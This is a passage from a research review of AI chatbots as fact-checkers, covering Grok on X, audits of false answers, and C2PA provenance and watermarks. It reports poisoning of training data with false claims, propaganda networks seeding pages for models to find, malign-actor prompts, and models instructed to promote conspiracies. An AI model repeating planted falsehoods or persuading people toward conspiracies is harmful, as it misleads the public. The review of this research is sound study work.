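Users can't easily check the bot's answers. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Certified fact-checkers, by contrast, have to document their evidence.

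### Thirty answers for every visible note

Wack and Warren studied what happens to posts that people doubt. They took a 10% random sample of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", a total of 47,899 queries. After they removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts remained. They matched the posts to the Community Notes data released on 1 October 2026, so every post had had seven months to receive a note.

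Volunteers or AI note writers had proposed a note on 15.6% of the posts, and 3.3% (968 posts) had a visible one. The share with a visible note was still only 5.3% when the researchers weighted posts by likes. Grok had answered at least 30,390 of the queries, or about thirty for every post with a visible note. The ratio in the full data is probably higher, because a larger sample would add questions about the same popular posts faster than it would add new posts.

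Grok's answers reach far fewer people than visible notes do. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. Nearly 80% of requests were replies inside existing threads, where casual readers rarely look. A visible note appears on the post itself. If a false post has 100,000 views, thirty Grok replies with 44 views each would total about 1,300 views, a little over 1% of the post's.

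Those few viewers include the person who asked, who already has doubts. People who believed the post had no reason to ask. These bots score close to zero on the formula for spread prevented, because a reply deep in a thread doesn't put a correction on the post. They do better on belief repaired, but only among people who were already unsure.

Grok could reduce the number of public corrections if people ask it instead of contributing to Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X in March 2025 to predict how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the predicted trend. The evidence that Grok caused the decline is weak, because the baseline was short and included the start of a new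 US presidency, when political argument on X may have been unusually heavy. Bobek and colleagues also found no sign that posts with more Grok requests were more or less likely to get a visible note.

### People who doubt what is true

Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts and called 51.4% of those true. Wack and Warren draw attention to the error of doubting something true. Fact-checks and notes deal almost entirely with the opposite error, believing something false.

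Community Notes can't show readers a note saying that a post is *not* misleading. Contributors can write such notes, and they wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the sample, or 27.3% of all the notes there. X's published code prevents these notes from appearing under a post, however well people rate them. Raters called them helpful more often than they did notes flagging a post as misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%).

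Professional fact-checkers could publish more confirmations but seldom do. Wack and Warren examined 115,952 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that 8% were "true". The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. One exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no. Its verdicts were "true" 73.7% of the time, which suggests that the low share elsewhere comes mainly from how fact-checkers choose claims.

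A weakness of the 51.4% figure is that it relies on Grok's own verdicts. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of 600 queries, and it agreed with about four fifths each of Grok's clear "true" and "false" verdicts, but both bots could make the same mistake. Suppose Grok wrongly rates a quarter of false posts as true, in line with the range Glauser reports, and rates every true post correctly. If 35 of every 100 doubted posts were true, Grok would rate 51 as true, including 16 of the 65 false ones. The real share could therefore be closer to a third than a half, which would still be about four times the share of "true" verdicts from professionals.

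The people who ask may not all disbelieve the post. Some are curious, and some are mocking the author. A model that Wack and Warren used to sort the queries judged 24.4% to be rhetorical or to contain no question. Excluding those raised the true share slightly, to 53.2%, but someone who half believes a post can still ask a sincere question about it.

The omission still matters. The experiments described earlier found that warnings about misinformation can lower belief in true claims, and a system that only labels claims "false" cannot repair that damage. Wack and Warren suggest testing public display of notes that confirm a post. Raters already spend time on these notes, so showing them would take little extra work. However, a "true" label could give undeserved credibility to a post that is accurate but misleading in context.

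### What an AI's verdict does to belief

The first large experiment was discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks written by people, and some saw none.

Human fact-checks raised discernment, measured here as the percentage of true headlines believed minus the percentage of false ones believed, by 18 points. Participants who had to read ChatGPT's checks scored 4.5 points lower than those who saw none, a difference that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and gave uncertain answers on thirteen.

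| ChatGPT's verdict | Effect on belief in the headline |
|---|---|
| True headline, called false | Fell by 12.8 points |
| False headline, "unsure" | Rose by 9.1 points |

An "unsure" verdict on a false headline thus did harm, perhaps because people took it to mean the story might be true. Nearly all the benefit of the human checks came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often, while the effect on false headlines was small. This supports Wack and Warren's argument, because the AI checker could rarely confirm that a headline was true and so missed most of the available gain.

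Readers don't seem to discount a fact-check merely because AI produced it. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew AI was involved. ChatGPT's poor result is therefore more likely due to the quality of its checks, and quality has improved. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional ones do in other studies.

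Longer conversations can do more to change people's beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against their reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later, whereas an ordinary fact-check loses about half its effect in a week.

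Later work repeated the approach with newer theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). All participants were Americans who held conspiratorial views of the event. Those who discussed it with a model ended up believing the theories less than control participants, who either talked to a model about something else or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, they also seemed less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, but only in some of the analyses.

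A chatbot has been much less effective at teaching people to check claims themselves. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on real photographs with false captions. One group had a five-step conversation about the picture, the caption, the source and the evidence before the chatbot gave its verdict. Others got links or a written explanation, and a control group got nothing.

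The chatbot group improved most at first, but only slightly (d = 0.097). A week later, without the chatbot, the advantage was gone. In India, the chatbot group had lost ground to the control group even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that people came to trust the chatbot's verdict without learning how the chatbot reached it. They cite a smaller study by Rani and colleagues in which people were less accurate four weeks after losing access to an AI assistant than before they first used it.

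Differences in study design help reconcile these results. In the 2024 conversations, each person discussed a belief they already held, and the model replied to their own reasons. Jaidka and colleagues chose the claims, followed a fixed script and then tested whether people could judge claims on their own. An AI may be able to change someone's mind about one claim without making them better at judging other claims.

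All of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers arranged people's encounters with chatbots. Neither Wack and Warren nor Bobek and colleagues observed whether people who asked Grok believed its answers.

### Breaking news

Chatbots are least reliable during breaking news, when people most want them. Grok named the wrong hero for hours after the Bondi Beach attack, and Mantzarlis (2026) adds in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that it confidently spread misinformation about the killing of Alex Pretti and US strikes on Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found inaccurate and contradictory verifications. Cameron Martel, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that language models have no existing body of information about what is happening now. Searching the web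 helps only if accurate reports are already online, and in the first hours a site like The Daily may have the most detailed story.

These may be the worst cases. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story but accepts that it may be right more often than wrong across many posts. Long-running falsehoods are easier, and Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked them. The experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings also show that a model can reduce false beliefs within days of an event. But the researchers had already told the model which side to argue, so they tested only whether people can be persuaded early in a story. A bot on X also has to work out what happened.

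Bots do better once a person has checked the claim. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) tracks how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, around the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Grok mentioned it three times the day before the attack, 147 times on the day and 214 times the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total was 560 mentions in 17 languages, and Factnameh had published 92 fact-checks and reports. After a strike killed 160 children at a school in Minab, some posts denied that key footage came from the school, and Grok repeatedly passed on Factnameh's finding that it did.

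Here the bot solved two problems for fact-checkers by translating their findings and delivering them to people when they asked. But it depended completely on the fact-checkers' work, and a bot may be unable to use the work of an organisation that blocks it. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

### One company's model

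A chatbot's operator can change what it tells millions of people, and users may not notice. After Grok began giving strange answers about South Africa in 2025, Angie Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP in a story carried by The Sun Malaysia that she was especially concerned about how Grok handled very sensitive matters "after receiving instructions to provide pre-authorized answers".

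In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a public fact-checking bot is accurate.

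In the same experiments, telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the damage. Mantzarlis finds that Grok still relies on sources that Elon Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. Users can also ask a second bot, but conflicting answers show only that at least one is wrong.

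### Partisan trust

Which chatbot people ask for fact-checks already depends partly on their political party. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true for Perplexity. In their survey experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

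Some people, though, may accept a correction from AI more readily than one from a fact-checker. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated feed in which invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Labels attributed to AI reduced engagement with the false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. The effects were small. All the labels together lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

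The partisan reaction seems to be more to Grok's name than to AI in general. A platform could avoid it by leaving the model's name off its labels, but then readers could not tell whose model had judged the claim.

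## False answers from AI assistants and the sources behind them

People often ask AI assistants what happened, or why, rather than whether a claim is true. They take the reply as information and have little reason to doubt it if it is false.

### Where a false answer comes from

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is false, and the model can repeat it. The model can also produce false statements that appear nowhere in the text, known as hallucinations, because a likely sentence isn't always true. *New sources of inaccuracy* explains that filters and web search reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them.

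In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured how a falsehood in training text resurfaces in a model's answers. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on a small batch of text in which the false posts made up less than 2%, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. It repeated the false claim in 15 of 36 answers, 13 of which were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson. When trained on the same amount of neutral text instead, it did so once. The experiment shows that a false claim can pass from training text into answers, but not how often this happens in commercial models, where the claim would be far more diluted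 in the training data.

Most assistants can now search the web before they answer, so a false page can affect a reply without entering the training data. Full Fact asked several models whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact regularly debunks.

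The wording of the question also matters, because a user can build the falsehood into it. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 debunked claims, posing sometimes as a user checking the claim and sometimes as one who believed it. GPT-4o's citations went to unreliable sources 1.8% of the time for the checker and 2.7% for the believer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Perplexity showed no increase. Leading questions thus seem to have little effect on which sources an assistant cites, though they may have more effect on what it concludes from them.

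Finally, an assistant may find few good pages on a question. Researchers call this a data void, a term they first used for search engines. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in assistants, which draw on whatever pages exist when no credible outlet has covered a subject.

### Nothing to attach a correction to

In November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its voice assistant, Alexa, gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. Tian and Rizoiu point out that the answers came to light because a user heard them. There was no post to annotate, just as there is none when someone talks privately with a chatbot today.

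Assistants also write a new answer each time, so two people who ask the same question may get opposite replies. On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers, and on average two copies of Gemini gave conflicting answers to the same question 17% of the time.

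Those two numbers suggest how far luck decided who got the false answer. If Gemini had failed on particular questions every time, its copies would never have disagreed. If every question had carried the same 13.5% risk, two copies would have disagreed with probability

**2 × 0.135 × 0.865 ≈ 23%**

The observed 17% is much closer to the second case. The estimate rests on only 14 false answers, and copies of the other three chatbots disagreed less often, 3–4% of the time. But where answers vary like this, a fact-checker who tries to reproduce a falsehood that a user reported may get a correct answer and see nothing to correct.

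### What audits have found

Researchers can't read people's conversations with chatbots, so they ask the questions themselves and grade the replies. NewsGuard has done this the longest. In a typical round, it tests ten or eleven chatbots on ten false claims spreading that month, asking about each claim in three ways: as an innocent user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as a "malign actor" who wants help spreading it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025.

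| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year that the headline describes. Ten claims are too few for a stable average, because one month's falsehoods may be harder than another's. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), which tested ChatGPT-5.2 and ten other chatbots. NewsGuard repeated the test in May 2026 but published no overall rate on that round's public page.

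The scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable. Euronews (2025) lists the August 2025 rates of false answers, which range from 57% for Inflection's Pi and 47% for Perplexity to 17% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. Each chatbot answered only three prompts on each of ten claims, so the gap between Gemini and Claude is two answers out of 30.

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. They judged sourcing, impartiality and the separation of fact from opinion as well as accuracy, and found significant issues in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. An October 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union put the figure at 45%. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) presents that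 as an error rate, which may be too strong if the graders again counted poor sourcing and missing context.

A study in the journal BMJ Open tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025 with 50 health questions each. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly so. A reader who followed these answers without professional advice could come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. A shortage of reliable pages on the last three topics could explain this pattern, but the study did not test for it.

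The most recent of these audits has the most encouraging result. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access (Huo). The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six rejected the premise. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) offered no challenge to the narrative, compared with 18 of 120 first pages of search results (15%).

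If anything, the comparison favored the search engines, because a page of results passed if one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, even if the links above it did. On the other hand, one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may account for some of the 18 failures. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and failed to debunk most of them.

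### Why the figures disagree

Much of the variation in these rates comes from what the auditors counted as failure. Four of the studies support two rates each, depending on how strictly one counts.

| Audit | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | False or no answer: 49% | False answer: 18% |
| BBC, December 2024 | Any significant issue: 51% | Factual error, in answers citing the BBC: 19% |
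| BMJ Open, February 2025 | Somewhat or highly problematic: 50% | Highly problematic: 20% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Anything short of a clear debunk: about 25% | No challenge at all: 7% |

The BBC's narrow figure comes from Tech.co's *Study*. Neither column suits every purpose. One of the muddled answers in NPR's test concerned an invented story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI credited the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped earlier would have been misled.

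Hostile questions also raise the failure rates. If a chatbot fails on 15% of innocent questions, 15% of leading questions and 60% of malign ones, its average across the three types is 30%, twice what an ordinary user would experience. NewsGuard defends the malign prompts because propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a fair reason to test for misuse, but a person who asks for a false article already knows it is false, so the answer doesn't deceive them. It adds to the supply of false posts, which corrections can reach. The BMJ Open researchers also wrote questions meant to strain the models, and they accept that this may have overstated the problem.

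The claims also differed in age. NewsGuard's regular rounds use claims from the same month, when few outlets have debunked them, while some of NPR's narratives had been around for seven months. Age probably also explains why Perplexity was the second-worst chatbot in NewsGuard's August 2025 round but cited the most credible sources of the four assistants that Vykopal and colleagues tested that year. The researchers took their claims from fact-checkers' archives, so there was always a good page to find. Another difference is that they graded the sources, and an assistant can cite a sound page and still misreport it.

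NewsGuard sells its ratings and its catalogue of false claims to AI companies as safeguards (NewsGuard, 2025), so a high failure rate is good for its business. Alyukov and colleagues complain that its best-known report on Russian propaganda did not include all the prompts or the rules for grading answers. AI companies, however, benefit from low failure rates. Google told NPR that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that the questions were rare in normal use.

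Studies that asked chatbots about known propaganda, mostly without hostile prompts, agree more closely than the headlines suggest. Chatbots plainly supported the false claim in 5% of the answers Alyukov and colleagues collected and failed to challenge it in 7% of those NPR collected. In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a study of 63 fabrications from influence operations, four leading models repeated the falsehood in 3% of 2,268 responses and left the reader unable to tell whether it was true in another 16%. When asked about known propaganda, chatbots now give vague answers more often than they repeat the falsehood. It is less clear that this holds for breaking news, health or languages other than English.

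### Refusing to answer

An assistant that declines a question can't give a false answer. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that before the British general election in July 2024, Google's Gemini often refrained from answering questions about the vote, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered. In August 2024 chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions, often because the events were later than their training data, but by August 2025 they declined none. NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search, which let chatbots answer questions about current events but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

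The share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, but the share that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Refusals fell from 31% to zero, replaced by 17 points of false answers and 14 points of correct ones. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than none. If a false answer does as much harm as a debunking does good, users ended up slightly worse off, and if it does half as much harm, they gained. Among only the questions that chatbots answered, the false share rose less, from 26% to 35%.

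Better searching can reduce both how often chatbots refuse to answer and how often they repeat false claims. In July 2025, they refused only 5% of the questions and repeated only 20% of the false claims.

In a passage quoted by The Decoder, NewsGuard also criticizes the old habit of refusing to answer, calling its safety an "illusion" that "left users in the dark". A person who gets no answer may keep believing the claim or look for an answer from a less reliable source. A vague answer may do more harm than a refusal, because in the 2024 experiment described earlier, ChatGPT 3.5's "unsure" verdicts on false headlines made people believe them more.

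Companies can also stop their assistants from answering particular questions. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had gotten wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This stops a known false answer quickly, but someone has to find it first, and a slightly different question may bring it back.

### Planted pages and data voids

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. The network has published millions of articles that few people read, and NewsGuard suspected it of "grooming" AI models by publishing in bulk so that its claims would enter training data and search results. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a 24% failure rate on the network's claims, counting refusals as failures.

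Alyukov and colleagues designed their April 2025 test to examine this explanation. Five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned famous claims that reputable media had debunked, and five closely followed details that only Pravda articles had reported. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 of the 416 answers (8%), nearly all of them from Copilot, and four of those answers used the site to support a false claim. None of the 96 answers about the famous claims cited a Pravda site. The researchers concluded that the network's pages appear where no reputable source has covered the subject, and that users would rarely see them.

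This is good evidence against the idea that bulk publishing has changed models' answers across the board. It is weaker evidence against planting falsehoods for models to find through web search, because planted pages would also surface only where nothing better competes with them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. No credible outlet will have covered an invented event, so anyone who asks about it will find only the invented account. Lawfare gives the example of false stories that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury properties with stolen aid. The stories linked him to particular villas and hotels, and when NewsGuard asked ten leading models about them, several repeated the claim and cited Russian propaganda sites.

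Vykopal and colleagues' figures suggest a similar middle position. On claims about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants they tested cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. If the assistants' almost 29,000 citations were split evenly across the study's five subjects, disinformation made up about 2% of the citations on the war.

The difference between the two explanations matters mainly because they point to different remedies. Companies could block the planted sites if planting were the whole problem. But if the problem is that no reliable page answers the question, another unreliable page will replace each blocked one until somebody, such as a fact-checker, publishes a good one.

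### Whether fact-checks reach the assistants

Assistants that search the web find fact-checks easily. In Vykopal and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations, Perplexity in 80% and Qwen Chat in 63%. These are best-case figures, because fact-checkers had already checked every claim in the test.

In a Full Fact trial that began in February 2026, reporters about to publish a fact-check wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors.

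That total combines two lists. The first contains 33 claims on which at least one model made an error before Full Fact published, and the second contains six on which there were errors afterwards. On five of the six, a model repeated its original mistake. Grok, for example, still treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. On the sixth, Grok replaced one false statement about Zohran Mamdani with another, that he was not the mayor of New York. So if reporters asked again about all 33 claims, errors disappeared on about four fifths of them.

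The fact-checks probably led to many of the corrections, because several of the corrected answers cited them. But other outlets were often debunking the same claims at the same time, and some answers might have changed anyway, as Gemini's did between copies. Full Fact doesn't say how many claims it tested, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection that differs from the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos. Twenty-seven of the 33 claims in the first list involved a picture or video, and a model that can't open the link has to answer without seeing the picture or video. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. By then the fact-checks were online, so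 the retest could not show what answers users would have received earlier.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, offers evidence on a larger scale. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of the rest. The overall rate was 81%, which implies that fact-checkers had debunked about 18 of the 63 fabrications. If the fact-checks caused the whole difference, they cut the models' failure rate on those fabrications from 24% to 7%.

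The fact-checks may not have caused all of it. Fact-checkers choose prominent claims, and news reports about those claims would also help a model recognise them. The study has one piece of evidence that the checks themselves contributed. When a correction appeared early enough to enter a model's training data, the model tended to use that correction's particular vocabulary. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

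If the effect is real, it would partly solve the problem of reach, because one fact-check that an assistant draws on can improve its replies to everyone who asks, including people who would never visit a fact-checker's website. Delay would still be a problem, since a fact-check can't help people who ask before it exists.

### Correcting the model itself

A company can also try to correct a model's false answers by retraining it on true statements. Tian and Rizoiu tested this by training a model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then on the correct ones. When asked directly, the model ranked the true capital higher in 96–100% of comparisons, so the correction had worked by the usual test.

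They then tested whether the model could use the fact. In their game, a board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is among a given four of them. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. The corrected model's answers led to the right capital on 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. A model that had never seen the false statements but received the same retraining scored 88.4%.

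The corrected model picked Berlin, the false capital, on only 25 of 825 boards. But its yes-or-no answers had become almost random, so retraining had restored its ability to state the correct capital but not to reason from that fact.

That result came from a harsh test in which false statements replaced the true ones. When Tian and Rizoiu added the false statements beside the true ones, the model's score fell from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after it. The web normally contains both versions of a disputed fact, so the milder result is probably the better guide to commercial models. Both tests used a single model and three runs.

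In the bushfire study, the false figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3 as training continued, but the model's estimates of how many people had been charged stayed far too high. The number of estimates that would have led to a wrong decision rose slightly, from 78 to 86 out of 96. An auditor who searched the answers for "183" would have thought the problem was nearly gone. Much of the harm came from the posts' wording. Text that gave the correct number, 24, but called it "arrests for arson" still led the model to assert arson arrests in 58% of its answers, while text that described the charges accurately never did. People show something similar in the continued influence effect, where they keep relying on misinformation after it has been corrected. The practical lesson for fact-checkers whose articles may become training data is to give the full correct account as well as the correct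 figure.

### Controlling the sources, and what it costs

The most direct remedy for false answers is to control which sources the assistant uses. The strictest way is curated retrieval, in which the assistant answers from a collection that people have vetted. In tests with summaries of PolitiFact's articles, DeVerna and colleagues found that this works very well on claims the collection covers. But the collection holds only what somebody has already checked, so it has nothing on an attack that happened this morning, and an assistant limited to it would be useless for most questions.

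Source ratings cover more ground. The assistant searches the open web but ignores or demotes sites with poor records. But false claims also appear on respectable sites. *SWARM* (2026), a collection of search results human-labelled for Russian propaganda, tested a blocklist of known propaganda sites. The list caught 41% of the pages supporting the propaganda on news sites, 22% of those on blogs and 3% of those on research institutes' sites. Of the 251 pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international or fact-checking sites, which no company would block.

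Judging each page by its content catches more but also removes good material. GPT-5-nano found 76% of the propaganda pages in *SWARM*, but 35% of the pages it flagged did not support propaganda. Many of those only reported on a subject that propagandists also write about. Ratings also give whoever issues them influence over millions of answers. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources models cited when searching the web already leaned strongly liberal. A rating system that added to that lean could lose the trust of conservative users.

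An assistant can lower its risk of citing disinformation by citing fewer pages. In Vykopal and colleagues' test, Perplexity cited about six pages per conversation and included a disinformation source in 3.5% of conversations. GPT-5 cited about 20 and included one in 15%. If each citation had a 0.7% chance of being a disinformation site, the chance of including at least one would be about 4% with six citations and 13% with 20, so the number of citations explains most of the gap. Citing fewer pages also narrows the range of sources. Perplexity drew on 754 different sites and GPT-5 on 2,425.

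Developers can also filter the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda before training, which they believe nobody had done before. They filtered partly by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses anything that contradicts the official line. Filtering before training avoids having to correct the model later, when correction may only partly work. But a topic filter also discards honest Russian-language writing on those subjects, and it doesn't affect pages the assistant finds by searching.

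Under licensed feeds, AI companies would pay fact-checkers for verdicts in a form that software can use as soon as they appear. Assistants would find new checks sooner, and fact-checking organisations that have lost much of their funding would gain income. Few have such an agreement so far. They would also become dependent on firms whose products some of them audit, and Meta's withdrawal from its American fact-checking programme showed how quickly such income can disappear.

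When there is no reliable page to retrieve, rate or license, an assistant can still tell the user that it doesn't know. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines put a warning on questions that fall into a data void and pass it to the assistants that use their results. Some search engines already show such warnings, but inconsistently.

Warnings and refusals would be more common in some languages than in others. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that they relied mainly on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages, and did worse on news in Hindi. An assistant that declined to answer whenever it found too few trusted pages would therefore refuse most often in the languages that rating companies and fact-checkers cover least.

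## Labels, watermarks and other controls on AI-made content

Fact-checks, community notes and chatbot verdicts all require someone to judge a claim first. A label showing that a video came from an AI generator doesn't, so it can be on the post from the first view. Remaining exposure in the formula for spread prevented would then be 100%, compared with roughly 25% to 42% for a typical community note.

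But such a label shows only what tool made a picture, not whether the claim is true. The old video of Dubai airport that people passed off as the attack on Riyadh would get no label, because a camera recorded it. The AI picture of the Ryanair cabin window would get one, although the accident happened. Since most claims in fact-checkers' samples involve no AI, even perfect labelling would miss most falsehoods.

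### Signed records of origin

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI, maintains a standard for signed records called Content Credentials. The process has four steps:

1. The generator writes a record into the picture's file, naming the tool and noting the use of AI.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the picture.
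3. It signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the company holds.
4. A platform uses the company's public key to confirm the signature, then recalculates the hash to confirm that the picture is unchanged.

Editing software can add an entry to the record and sign it again. Some cameras also sign their photographs, so the system can help confirm genuine pictures as well as expose fakes. Viewers see a label or icon only if the platform reads the record and chooses to display one.

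The signature protects the record against tampering but not deletion. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and platforms often remove the record when they compress uploads. The resulting file looks the same as one that never had a record. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. According to the article's entry in the AI Incident Database, none of them kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was AI-made.

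Incompatible formats cause further losses. Meta marks some of its AI images with a different kind of metadata, a standard from the press-technology body IPTC. IPTC found that Instagram recognised such images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes throughout a picture, soundtrack or video that people can't perceive but matching software can detect. Viewers normally won't know the mark is there unless a platform adds a label, but anyone can upload a file to Google's Gemini chatbot and ask whether it contains the mark.

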